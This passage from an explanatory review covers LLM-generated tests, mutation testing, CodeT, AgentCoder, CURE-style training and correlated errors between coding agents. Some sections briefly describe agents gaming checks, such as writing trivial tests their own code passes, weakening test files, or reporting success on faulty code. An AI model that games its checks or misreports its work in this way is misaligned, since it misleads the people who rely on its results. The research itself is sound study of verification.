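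Meta later used mutants to look for bugs in new code changes. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, a model inferred the purpose of a proposed change from its code, title and summary, and listed mistakes a programmer might make in implementing it. The system planted each mistake in the old version of the code, wrote tests to detect it, and ran those tests on the new version. For 7.9% of changes, at least one test passed on the old version and failed on the new one, a sign that the code's behaviour had changed. The figure was 1.6% when the system wrote mutation-guided tests without seeing the change.

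### Mutants that evade the existing tests

Existing tests kill most mutants at once because they already check the behaviour the mutants alter. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this waste by showing the model the tests before it chooses a fault. They give it the problem statement, a correct solution and the existing tests, and ask for a subtle bug that passes every test but gives a wrong result on some other valid input. The model looks for a gap in the tests, plans a small change, and then reasons through each test without running it to check that the change survives.

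A model given the shipping function and the tests with orders of 30 and 80 might move the threshold to 70. Both tests would still pass. The new test with an order of 50 would kill both this mutant and the one with `>`.

Kiele and colleagues checked such mutants automatically, using two sets of Python problems that have a few basic tests and a much larger number of hidden ones. A mutant succeeded if it passed the basic tests and failed at least one hidden test, which proved that it was not equivalent to the original program. Each model had one attempt per problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 144 of 164 mutants succeeded on the HumanEval problems, compared with 20 without the tests in the prompt. The rule-based tool mutmut made 2,841 mutants for the same problems, and 4.4% of them succeeded. On the second set, 378 problems from MBPP, Gemini's success rate was 79% with the tests and 23% without them.

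The benefit depends on how well the model can predict what code will do. GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded on only 32% of the HumanEval problems even with the tests in the prompt. Feedback from actual runs can partly replace the tests in the prompt. When Gemini could retry twice after seeing how its mutant had failed, its success rate rose to 98% with the tests in the prompt and to 84% without them.

Across the two sets, 65 of Gemini's mutants passed the hidden tests too, and one of the researchers examined each by hand. Nine were equivalent to the original, seven relied on an ambiguity in the problem statement, and 49 were real bugs that even the larger, hidden collection had missed. Kiele and colleagues measured the quality of the mutants, not of tests written to kill them, so their results show that the method finds gaps in a test suite but not how well a model would fill them.

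### Bugs modelled on past bugs

Even a mutant that exposes a gap may not resemble the mistakes programmers make in that kind of code. *Knowledge-Guided Synthetic Bug Feedback for LLM-Based Unit Test Generation* (Wang, Li and Zhi, 2026) gives an example from a library that writes CSV files. One of its methods decides whether to put quotation marks around a value, and a past version wrongly added them when the value was a single backslash. MUTGEN raised the method's mutation score from 40% to 75% but never tested that value.

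Their tool, KITE, inserts faults modelled on past bugs. A language model reads about 2,000 recorded bugs with their fixes and summarises what went wrong in each, where such a mistake could occur, and how to reproduce it. KITE groups similar records into patterns, such as a missing check for an empty value. For each new method, it looks for patterns that match the method's purpose or the structure of its code. The model then proposes an edit that would introduce the same kind of mistake, and an ordinary program applies the edit and confirms that the result compiles and behaves differently from the original.

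In KITE, a revised suite replaces the old one only if it passes on the correct method, detects the new synthetic bug, and still detects every synthetic bug that the old suite caught.

For the CSV method, KITE retrieved a past bug in which a program wrongly altered a character in a web address before writing it out. That code does an unrelated job but has a similar structure. KITE adapted the bug so that the CSV method would treat the backslash as a character requiring quotation marks, and the model wrote a test with a lone backslash. That test also detected the library's real bug.

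Wang, Li and Zhi ran KITE and six other methods on 172 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in open-source Java projects. They excluded the five projects involved from KITE's records and used GPT-5.4 for every method that needed a language model. Four of the methods compare as follows:

| Tool | Feedback | Mutation score | Real bugs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | Coverage, by search | 38.4% | 29.1% |
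| CoverUp | Missed lines and branches | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| MUTGEN | Surviving mutants | 55.4% | 52.3% |
| KITE | Synthetic bugs | 52.9% | 72.7% |

KITE's detection rate for real bugs was 20 percentage points higher than MUTGEN's, although its mutation score was slightly lower. When the researchers removed the synthetic bugs and kept the rest of KITE, its detection rate fell to 52.9%, so nearly all of its lead came from the choice of faults. KITE also used about 70% more text from the model per method than MUTGEN. All the tools wrote their tests from the corrected version of each method, so the detection rates measure how well the tests would catch such a bug if someone introduced it later.

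## The case that agents can check their own code by running tests

The tools described so far mostly take their expected results from the code they test. A coding agent that has just written a function can't safely do that, since the function may be wrong. People who think agents can check their own work instead have the agent derive expected results from the task description, run the code, and look into any mismatch.

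Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, argues that an agent with no way to check its output is "essentially guessing". Having a person find and report bugs is the slowest and most expensive kind of feedback, and Osmani would "always prefer a much better feedback loop to a slightly better model". Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* similarly tells readers who adopt only one practice to give the agent a way to check its own output.

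### What a model gains by running its code

Running code gives an agent information that its model did not generate. An agent that typed `>` by mistake in the shipping function may miss the error when it rereads the code, but if it runs the function on an order of 50, the function returns 5 whatever the model expected. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts execution with methods in which a model judges its answers by its own confidence or by a majority vote among them. Those methods can reinforce an error that the model makes consistently, while execution gives a more objective signal.

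It can also be easier to state the right result for one input than to write code that is right for every input. A program that finds the shortest route between any two towns needs an algorithm that works on every map. Testing it on a map of three towns only requires comparing the direct road with the detour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most important reason to check a model's code with tests, since models often struggle to find faults in their own solutions by other means.

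Finally, a disagreement between code and test is easy to detect. A correct program passes every correct test, so a reliable failure means that at least one of the two is wrong. CoverUp always attributed the failure to the test. The agent in *TDD-Agent* (2026) writes its tests before the code and may revise either one after a failure. When everything passes, it receives a suggestion to strengthen the tests, and it can stop once it is confident in the code.

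Agreement between a program and a test is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a wrong program passes a test that contains the same mistake. One response is to generate many programs and tests and see which agree.

### CodeT

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. It works as follows:

```
programs = 100 solutions to the task, written by the model
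tests    = up to 500 assertions for the task, from the same model
run every program on every test
group the programs that pass exactly the same tests
for each group:
    score = number of programs in it x number of tests they pass
return any program from the group with the highest score
```

In the paper's notation, a group S contains a set of programs S_x and the set of tests S_y that they all pass. Its score is f(S) = |S_x| × |S_y|. The model writes the tests from the task description without seeing the programs. Chen and colleagues also removed the worked examples from the descriptions so that the model could not copy correct tests from them.

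Suppose a model writes five versions of the shipping function and five tests:

| Programs | Order of 30, expects 5 | Order of 80, expects 0 | Order of 50, expects 0 | Order of 50, expects 5 | Order of 20, expects 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that use `>=` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| One that uses `>` | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| One that always charges 5 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 × 2 = 2 |

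Two of the five tests are wrong, but the correct programs still rank first. They pass no more tests than the program with `>`, but they rank higher because there are more of them. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that the model produces programs and tests independently of each other, and that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so two of them rarely pass the same set of tests by chance.

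In their experiments, they used the square root of the number of programs because they thought passing more tests should count for more than having more programs that behave alike. With the plain product, one program that passes five tests ties with five programs that pass one test each. With the square root, the single program scores 5 and the group of five scores about 2.2.

One of their real cases involves a boundary much like the one in the shipping function. The task was to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226 of the model's tests, while the 61 correct programs passed only 218. Counting tests alone would have picked a wrong program, but the correct group ranked first because it was larger.

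With code-davinci-002, a now outdated OpenAI model from 2022, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single submitted program from 47.0% to 65.8%. The share rose from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP, and from 0.7% to 2.1% on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. CodeT needs at least one correct program to choose, so it helped little on CodeContests, where the model could barely do the task. On HumanEval, the model wrote a correct program within 100 attempts for 92.1% of the problems, which left CodeT plenty of room to improve on a single attempt.

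Both parts of the score mattered. Ranking groups by the number of programs alone gave 55.9% on HumanEval, and ranking by tests alone gave 58.4%. With the weaker code-cushman-001, ranking by tests alone gave 29.9%, below the 33.5% from a single attempt. The quality of the tests also mattered. When Chen and colleagues ran programs from CodeGen, another weak model, against tests written by code-davinci-002, the share of problems solved rose from 36.7% to 47.7%.

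Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies the same agreement score to discard invalid tests. That second use needs some care because better code selection does not mean that the tests are correct. Liang and colleagues make this distinction, and the table above shows that a set of tests can select the right program even when two in five of them are wrong.

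### A separate agent for the tests

CodeT chooses among finished programs, whereas a coding agent usually repairs a single program. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that repairs code using tests from a separate agent. A programmer agent writes the function. A test designer agent, which sees the task but not the code, writes typical cases, edge cases and cases with large inputs. An ordinary script runs the tests and sends any error messages to the programmer agent, which revises the code. The cycle repeats until every test passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

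Huang and colleagues kept the code from the test designer because they expected tests written straight after the code, in the same conversation, to take on its errors. If the code overlooks an edge case, the tests may overlook it as well. They compared several set-ups with GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Set-up | HumanEval problems solved | MBPP problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer agent alone | 61.0% | 47.9% |
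| Programmer agent reads the designer's tests, but nothing runs them | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| The script runs only the few tests given in the task | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| One agent writes the code and then the tests | 71.3% | 79.4% |
| Full system with a separate test designer | 79.9% | 89.9% |

The second row bears on whether running the tests helps. The model improved by 3 points on HumanEval when it was given the tests to read, and by almost 19 when the tests were run and the errors returned. Part of the larger gain may come from several rounds of repair, though the full system had already reached 74.4% after one round.

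Separating the roles made the tests much more accurate. On HumanEval, 87.8% of the designer's tests were correct, compared with 61.0% when one agent wrote both code and tests. On MBPP the figures were 89.9% and 51.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that doing both jobs distracts the model and that seeing the code biases it, but these effects can't be separated in this comparison. The same model played both roles in every set-up, so the improvement came from separate prompts and conversations.

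With GPT-4, AgentCoder solved 96.3% of HumanEval and 91.8% of MBPP, up from 67.6% and 68.3% for the model alone. Problems like these are no longer a very useful test of current agents. When Sion and April sampled 20 tasks from extended versions of the two sets in 2026, their agent solved 19, which left too few faults to compare ways of finding them.

### Training a coder and a tester together

CodeT and AgentCoder use existing models without further training. Newer work uses reinforcement learning to train models to write both better code and better tests. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In co-evolving training, each skill is meant to supply practice material for the other. The tester learns what typical mistakes look like from the coder's failed programs, and better tests make it harder for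 a wrong program to pass.

CURE, the method that Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced in June 2025, trains a single model in both roles. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. CURE runs every program on all of these tests and on a set of trusted tests that came with the problem. A program earns a point for each trusted test it passes, and CURE treats it as correct if it passes them all. A self-written test is scored like this:

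```
if the test passes on every correct program:
    reward = number of incorrect programs that fail it
else:
    reward = -(number of incorrect programs that pass it)
```

CURE's rule gives no reward to a test so easy that every program passes it, and it penalises a wrong test for each wrong program that passes. A simpler rule that gave a test 1 point when all the correct programs passed it would encourage those easy tests.

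They describe CURE as needing no ground-truth code. This is true, since it uses no reference solutions, but the trusted tests still decide which programs count as correct. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, before and after training were:

| Problem set | Self-written tests that are correct | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved by picking from 16 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
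| LiveBench | 27.8% → 73.3% | 36.4% → 47.5% | 51.7% → 60.2% |
| MBPP | 72.8% → 91.6% | 76.3% → 78.5% | 83.2% → 88.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% → 81.4% | 33.5% → 40.5% | 45.1% → 50.5% |
| CodeContests | 43.8% → 86.0% | 25.6% → 32.1% | 33.4% → 44.4% |
| CodeForces | 20.7% → 82.3% | 7.3% → 12.1% | 12.5% → 25.9% |

For the last column, the model wrote 16 tests and submitted whichever program passed the most. Even before training, this beat a single attempt on every set. The CodeForces row is good evidence that a test can be easier to write than a solution. After training, the model solved 12% of these competition problems in one attempt but got 82% of its tests right. That 82% counts correct tests regardless of how many wrong programs they catch, so it probably includes some easy tests that catch few.

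Self-written tests helped less when a model was already good at a task. GPT-4.1-mini solved 88.4% of MBPP in one attempt and 88.2% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs. On CodeForces, it solved 22.8% in one attempt and 34.1% with the same procedure.

CURE's successors differ in what they use as ground truth. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train two separate models, a coder rewarded for passing tests and a tester rewarded when the coder's programs fail. They worry that a single model in both roles, if it saw the code, could write trivial tests that its own programs pass. With separate models, the tester can safely read the code and target its weak points. A tester rewarded only for failures could write tests with wrong expected results, so Code-A1 runs each test on a reference solution, corrects any wrong result, and also rewards the tester for the share of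 its tests that were valid.

*ACE* (2026) has the model write difficult inputs with no expected outputs, but it still selects its training programs partly by trusted tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) rewards a test in its second stage if the reference solution passes it and one particular wrong program fails it. A tester trained in any of these ways needs no reference code in later use, but Liang and colleagues caution against calling it independent of reference code, because its training depended on such code.

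ZeroCoder goes furthest in removing outside information. It runs the model's programs on the model's tests and uses an agreement rule such as CodeT's to select a group of programs that are probably correct. Programs in the group earn a reward. A test earns a reward if a program drawn at random from the group passes it, and a further reward based on the share of that program's mutants it kills. The second reward discourages tests that pass on everything. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and no trusted answers, this improved code generation by 14.5% and test generation by 15.6%, relative to the untrained model.

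Fan and colleagues also found a weakness they call selector drift. An agreement rule has built-in assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are. Training changes both, so the assumptions become outdated and the rule rewards wrong programs more often. Recalibrating the rule during training with just ten problems with trusted answers raised the improvements to 21.6% and 24.3%, close to the results of training with full ground truth. This is encouraging for the view that agents can largely supervise themselves, although a small amount of outside information still helped noticeably.

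### Practice on the Claude Code team

In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, a post about Anthropic's own developers, Osmani (November 2026) says that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. He says a developer can run only one or two agents at a time without verification loops, because someone has to check everything, but can run dozens or hundreds in parallel with them.

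Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes a verification loop as a process in which Claude repeatedly checks its work and tries to fix it. Some checks come with the project, such as its tests and its type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind. Developers can write others as skills, which are files of instructions for the agent. Members of the Claude Code team chain several skills together. One looks for bugs in a change, another simplifies the code, a third builds and runs the application to confirm that it works, and a fourth compares user interface changes with written design guidelines. A person steps in only when the chain passes them a problem.

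Osmani's evidence for these loops is an internal test on structured file generation, in which a separate grader checked Claude's work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This raised the success rate by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting in a loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. The figure is a best case on one kind of task, so it doesn't show how much software developers would gain. The grader also had a stated standard to apply, which an agent inventing its own tests may not have.

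Osmani most favors end-to-end tests, which carry out a whole task as a user would, such as adding an item to a cart, checking out and reaching the confirmation page. These tests are slower and less reliable than tests of single functions, but Osmani considers them hard to pass without working code because the whole feature either works or doesn't. This argument is convincing when a payment form fails to load, but less so when the shipping charge is wrong. An end-to-end test can place an order for 50 and read the total from the page, but the agent still has to know whether that total should include 5 for shipping. Osmani also recommends property tests and differential tests, which can work without a specified result for each input.

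Anthropic's course page *Give Claude a feedback loop* tells developers to save a test for a bug before asking for the fix, and to block the agent from editing test files while it works. The page calls a test handled this way "proof the bug is gone". These steps are good evidence that the agent didn't weaken the test, but the test's expected result still has to be right.

### How independent the errors must be

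All of these methods need the errors in the tests to be at least partly independent of the errors in the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues worked out a precise condition for the simplest method, which picks the program that passes the most self-written tests. Take a correct program and a wrong one. The correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. The result then depends on three quantities:

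- p, the share of the tests that are correct
- a, the chance that the wrong program passes a correct test
- b, the chance that the wrong program passes an incorrect test

```
μ = p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × b
```

Here μ is the correct program's average lead per test. If μ is above zero, the chance that the correct program passes more tests than the wrong one approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. For Qwen2.5-14B trained with CURE's reward, a was measured at 36.5% and b at 9.1%. With those values, μ is positive as long as more than about one test in eight is correct. In its strongest form, then, the view is that most of the tests can be wrong, provided the wrong program seldom passes those wrong tests.

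The condition fails when a model makes the same misreading in its code and its tests, as in the earlier case where it reads "from 50" as "above 50". Suppose nine tests in ten use other orders and are correct, and one in ten uses an order of 50 and expects a charge of 5. The wrong program passes all of them, so a and b are both 1 and μ is −0.1. Writing more tests then makes it more certain that the wrong program wins. A low average for b doesn't rule this out, because the average can combine many problems where b is near zero with a few where it is near 1. The theorem also treats each test as a separate random draw, which doesn't hold when one misreading affects them all.

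Chen and colleagues found that for 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 had written a correct program but CodeT did not rank its group first. They attributed about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model not understanding the task. In one ambiguous task, the description asked for the "sum" of the first and last values in a list. The top-ranked programs added up every value from the first to the last, and more of the model's programs followed this reading than the correct one.

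Supporters of self-checking know about this problem. Osmani acknowledges that a test can pass on a broken feature because the agent and the test "share a misunderstanding". *CoSPlay* (2026), which lets programs and tests improve each other without trusted answers, includes a step to break up wrong programs and wrong tests that support one another. Having a separate agent do the testing should help too, but Sion and April point out that it helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation by reading its code, reasoning or tests. Even then, two copies of one model may misread a sentence in the same way because they have the same training.

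## The case that self-written tests repeat the agent's own mistakes

Wrong code can pass its own tests if the model misread the task in the same way when writing both. Even if the model misread nothing, wrong code can end up with a passing suite because the loop keeps the tests it passes and drops the ones it fails. This second problem follows from logic alone, but the claim that a model repeats its own mistakes needs evidence.

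### Which tests the acceptance rule keeps

Suppose a tool runs on the faulty shipping function, the one with `>`, and keeps only the tests that pass. Fault-revealing and invalid tests both fail on the current code, so an accepted test "can only be weak or fault-enforcing by design", as Charoosaei and colleagues put it.

This argument holds regardless of the quality of the model or the kind of feedback. A better model will more often correctly expect a charge of 0 for an order of 50, and the tool will reject that test each time. Repair like MuTAP's can do more harm than rejection, because it changes the expected charge from 0 to 5, and the test will then fail if someone fixes the fault.

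The damage depends on how many of the kept tests are fault-enforcing. On the faulty function, the coverage loop would again stop after the orders of 30 and 80. Both tests are weak against this fault, so the loop would report full coverage without revealing the mistake, but the tests would still pass once the mistake was fixed. In real projects with planted faults, Charoosaei and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of generated tests were fault-enforcing.

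### When a surviving mutant is the correct program

Mutation feedback can make this worse. Suppose the test suite for the faulty function uses orders of 30 and 80. One of the mutation tool's standard changes turns `>` into `>=`, which produces the function the shop wanted. This mutant survives because both versions charge the same for those orders. The loop then gives the model the correct program as if it were faulty and prompts it to write a test that detects the fault.

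The two versions differ only on an order of 50, so the new test has to use that order. It must pass on the current function, which returns 5, and fail on the mutant, which returns 0. A test that expects 5 meets both conditions. A model given the shop's policy might write a test that expects 0, but the acceptance rule would discard it.

| Change to the faulty function | Order of 30, expects 5 | Order of 80, expects 0 | Order of 50, expects 5 |
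|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` becomes `total <= 50` | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| `total > 50` becomes `total >= 50` (the correct program) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| `total > 50` becomes `total >= 51` (equivalent) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The new test raises the mutation score from 60% to 80%, exactly as the test that expects 0 did for the correct function. The scores alone don't show whether a suite enforces the right threshold.

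The same reasoning holds for any faulty program. Suppose every test in a suite passes on the faulty program, and the suite has a perfect mutation score, meaning it kills every mutant. If one of those mutants is the correct program, at least one test must fail on it. That test is fault-enforcing, because it passes on the faulty program and fails on the correct one.

The correct program won't always be among the mutants. If the shop also wanted free shipping for members and the agent forgot it, no standard operator would add the missing rule. But mutation testing relies on the hypothesis that programmers write nearly correct programs. The better that hypothesis holds, the more likely a mutation tool is to produce the correct program by accident.

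This problem does not arise in the original theory, because Budd and colleagues took expected results from the function the programmer intended. If the expected result comes from the shop's policy, the surviving mutant even helps, because it leads the tester to try an order of 50. The policy requires 0 for that order, so the current function fails the test.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, left mutation scores out of their experiments on buggy code because mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the current code. That requirement excludes the tests that expose the bug, and they consider the resulting scores meaningless. It is less clear how many more bug-enforcing tests mutation feedback produces in practice. Charoosaei and colleagues guided their test generator by coverage, so their rates don't measure this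 effect.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

Even without an acceptance rule, a pass means little if wrong code passes about as often as right code. Bayes' rule gives the chance that code is right once its tests have passed:

```
                          P(right) × P(pass | right)
P(right | pass) = ---------------------------------------------------------
                  P(right) × P(pass | right) + P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong)
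```

Here P(right) is the chance that the code is right before any testing, and P(pass | wrong) is the chance that wrong code passes its tests.

Suppose an agent writes correct programs for 70 of 100 tasks, and 63 of them (90%) pass its self-written tests. The other seven fail because a test is invalid. If 40% of the 30 incorrect programs also pass, that adds 12. Then 63 of the 75 passing programs are correct, so a pass raises the chance that a program is correct from 70% to 84%. If 90% of the incorrect programs pass, that adds 27 instead, and the chance stays at 70%.

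| How often wrong code passes | Chance the code is right after a pass | Chance the code is right after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last row, a failure is as uninformative as a pass. Writing more tests helps only if they reject incorrect code more often than they reject correct code.

An average of 40% can also hide a large difference between two kinds of mistake. Suppose code with a typing slip passes 10% of the time and code based on a misreading passes 90% of the time. The average is 40% if three in eight wrong programs come from misreadings. But misreadings then account for more than four in five of the wrong programs that pass. Testing removes most of the slips, so the mistakes that remain are mainly those the tests share.

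When an agent keeps revising until every test passes, nearly all its finished programs pass, whether or not they are correct. The final pass on its own is therefore very weak evidence that a program is correct. Any gain in reliability comes from the agent's repairs, which increase the share of correct programs.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) compared models' scores on their own tests with their scores on the true tests for the same problems. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions scored up to 40% higher than on the true tests. When the model supplied random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, they scored at most 5% higher. The inputs also differed between these two setups, so wrong expected outputs may not explain the whole gap. On some problems that a model could not solve at all, its code still passed every test it had written.

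A model writes each word based on the text before it, so faulty code earlier in a conversation can lead it to repeat the mistake in its tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) found that models' tests detected 14% of faults when written after the faulty code and 25% when written from the task description alone. They deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect. Starting a new conversation removes the influence of the earlier code, but the model's training can still lead it to make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

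### Programmers who failed together

Software engineers argued about shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together once in a million runs.

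*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of that assumption. Working alone, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, based on 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Each program had to pass 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

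Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. Every shared fault analysed by then involved programs by students from both universities.

Many of these faults were subtle. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, not to a flaw in the specification.

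About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. One explanation they considered is that compilers and testing catch unusual mistakes and leave common ones. The same filtering happens in the Bayes calculation, where most of the wrong programs that pass come from misreadings.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students blamed the experiment's result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and objected that 200 acceptance test cases were too few. Their own experiment used six programs written under stricter rules, and only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

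In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered the charge of careless work by pointing out that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of cases on average. They also argued that the critics should have counted failures on the same input, because those are what make a vote go wrong, and seemingly unrelated faults had often caused them in the experiment. The critics had not tested statistically whether the programs failed independently. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had done so and, like Knight and Leveson, rejected independence.

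In their reply, Knight and Leveson argued that if programmers are likely to make certain errors, the people who prepare test data are likely to make them too. This argument applies directly to coding agents. They noted that in the critics' own experiment, testing after acceptance uncovered only five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that testing misses shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one small application they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming never helps.

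### Correlated errors between language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. They kept the original specification and varied the agent, model and programming language across 69 attempts. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance cases and went on to the million-case trial.

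| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the trial | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The failures clustered in two of the 15 conditions, both of which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave wrong answers. The same shortcut appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 158 pairs of programs from different agents, and in 87 of them both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

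The experiment also offers some support for self-checking. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so voting helped even though the programs' failures were correlated. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

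In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 contest problems to 12 models, many of them small or older, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. On typical inputs, about 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did. The high rate on edge cases is a problem for testing because tests are most useful there.

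They also found that a vote among five solutions achieved 44% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five solutions came from the same model. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution barely changed which tests its solutions failed. An agent that seeks a second opinion by prompting the same model differently may therefore gain less than it seems to.

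Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern outside programming in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

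*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

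It is unclear whether better models will reduce the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but that repeated solutions from one strong model still failed together. The failures shared by one model's solutions matter more for an agent that tests its own work, because the same model writes both the code and the tests.

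All these studies compare programs with other programs or answers with other answers. CURE's results showed that a model can often write correct tests for problems it can't solve, so errors in code and tests may coincide less often than errors in two programs.

### What an agent can do with a failing test

The argument about the acceptance rule applies to tools that change only the test suite. An agent can also change the program, so when a test reveals a fault, it can correct the function and keep the test. Likewise, an agent that receives the `>=` mutant can compare it with the request and discover that the mutant is right.

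This reply answers only part of the argument. If the agent stops with every test passing and the code is still faulty, each of those tests must be weak or fault-enforcing, as with a simpler tool. Investigating failures makes that outcome less common, but the agent's final report looks the same whether or not the code is faulty.

When a test fails, the agent also has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. Harman and colleagues call a test that fails on the current version a weak catching test, and a strong catching test if an oracle confirms that the code is at fault. Meta asked its engineers to make that judgment. An agent working alone has to rely on its own understanding of the task, which is enough to correct a typo but not a misreading of the task that is also built into its tests.

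Tools could make better use of failing tests than they usually do. Becker and colleagues report that tests written to guard existing code rarely catch a bug already in it, whereas attempts to write bug-catching tests also produce many useful guards. They suggest looking mainly for tests that fail and collecting the passing ones along the way. This would keep the failing tests that an acceptance rule discards, although a person or tool would still have to separate real bugs from false alarms.

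Some evidence suggests that self-written tests do expose mistakes. In *Coding Triangle*, models' solutions failed some of the models' own tests, so the tests caught at least some errors. Sion and April found no misreadings shared by the code and its tests when Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from precise specifications, five times each. The agent's own tests missed some behaviour, but the agent had implemented that behaviour correctly. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, so the study could not measure how often wrong code passes its own tests. Sion and April acknowledge that the strong model and precise specifications may have prevented misreadings.

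## The case for expected results that come from outside the agent

An agent that has read "from 50" as "above 50" can run and refine its own tests indefinitely without finding the mistake. A single test from someone who knows the shop's policy would expose it. People who hold the third view therefore still want the agent to refine its tests by feedback, but with expected results that come from outside the agent.

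### Conditions for independent evidence

Sion and April separate four things: what the stakeholders want (R), the written specification (S), the assumptions about the environment in which the program will run (W), and the program itself (P). Development succeeds if two statements hold:

```
P satisfies S
S and W together guarantee R
```

Testing against the specification checks only that P satisfies S. Suppose the shop wants free shipping from 50, but its written policy says "above 50" by mistake. The function with `>` satisfies that policy, so an independent tester will pass it. The assumptions can also fail. A function that checks `total > 49` correctly applies free shipping from 50 while order totals are whole numbers, but if the shop starts pricing in cents, an order of 49.50 will ship free. Sion and April leave both problems to people, who approve in advance what the tests must demonstrate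 and revise the assumptions when something goes wrong in production.

For checking the program against the specification, they set these conditions:

- Tests by the agent that built the program never count as evidence on their own.
- A separate verifier writes its first tests from the specification before it sees the code, and can't change them afterwards.
- The builder never sees the verifier's tests. It receives only counterexamples, each giving an input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it violates.
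- The verifier does not fix the faults it finds, because it would then be a second builder.
- The final report lists what nobody has verified, and a person decides whether to release the program.

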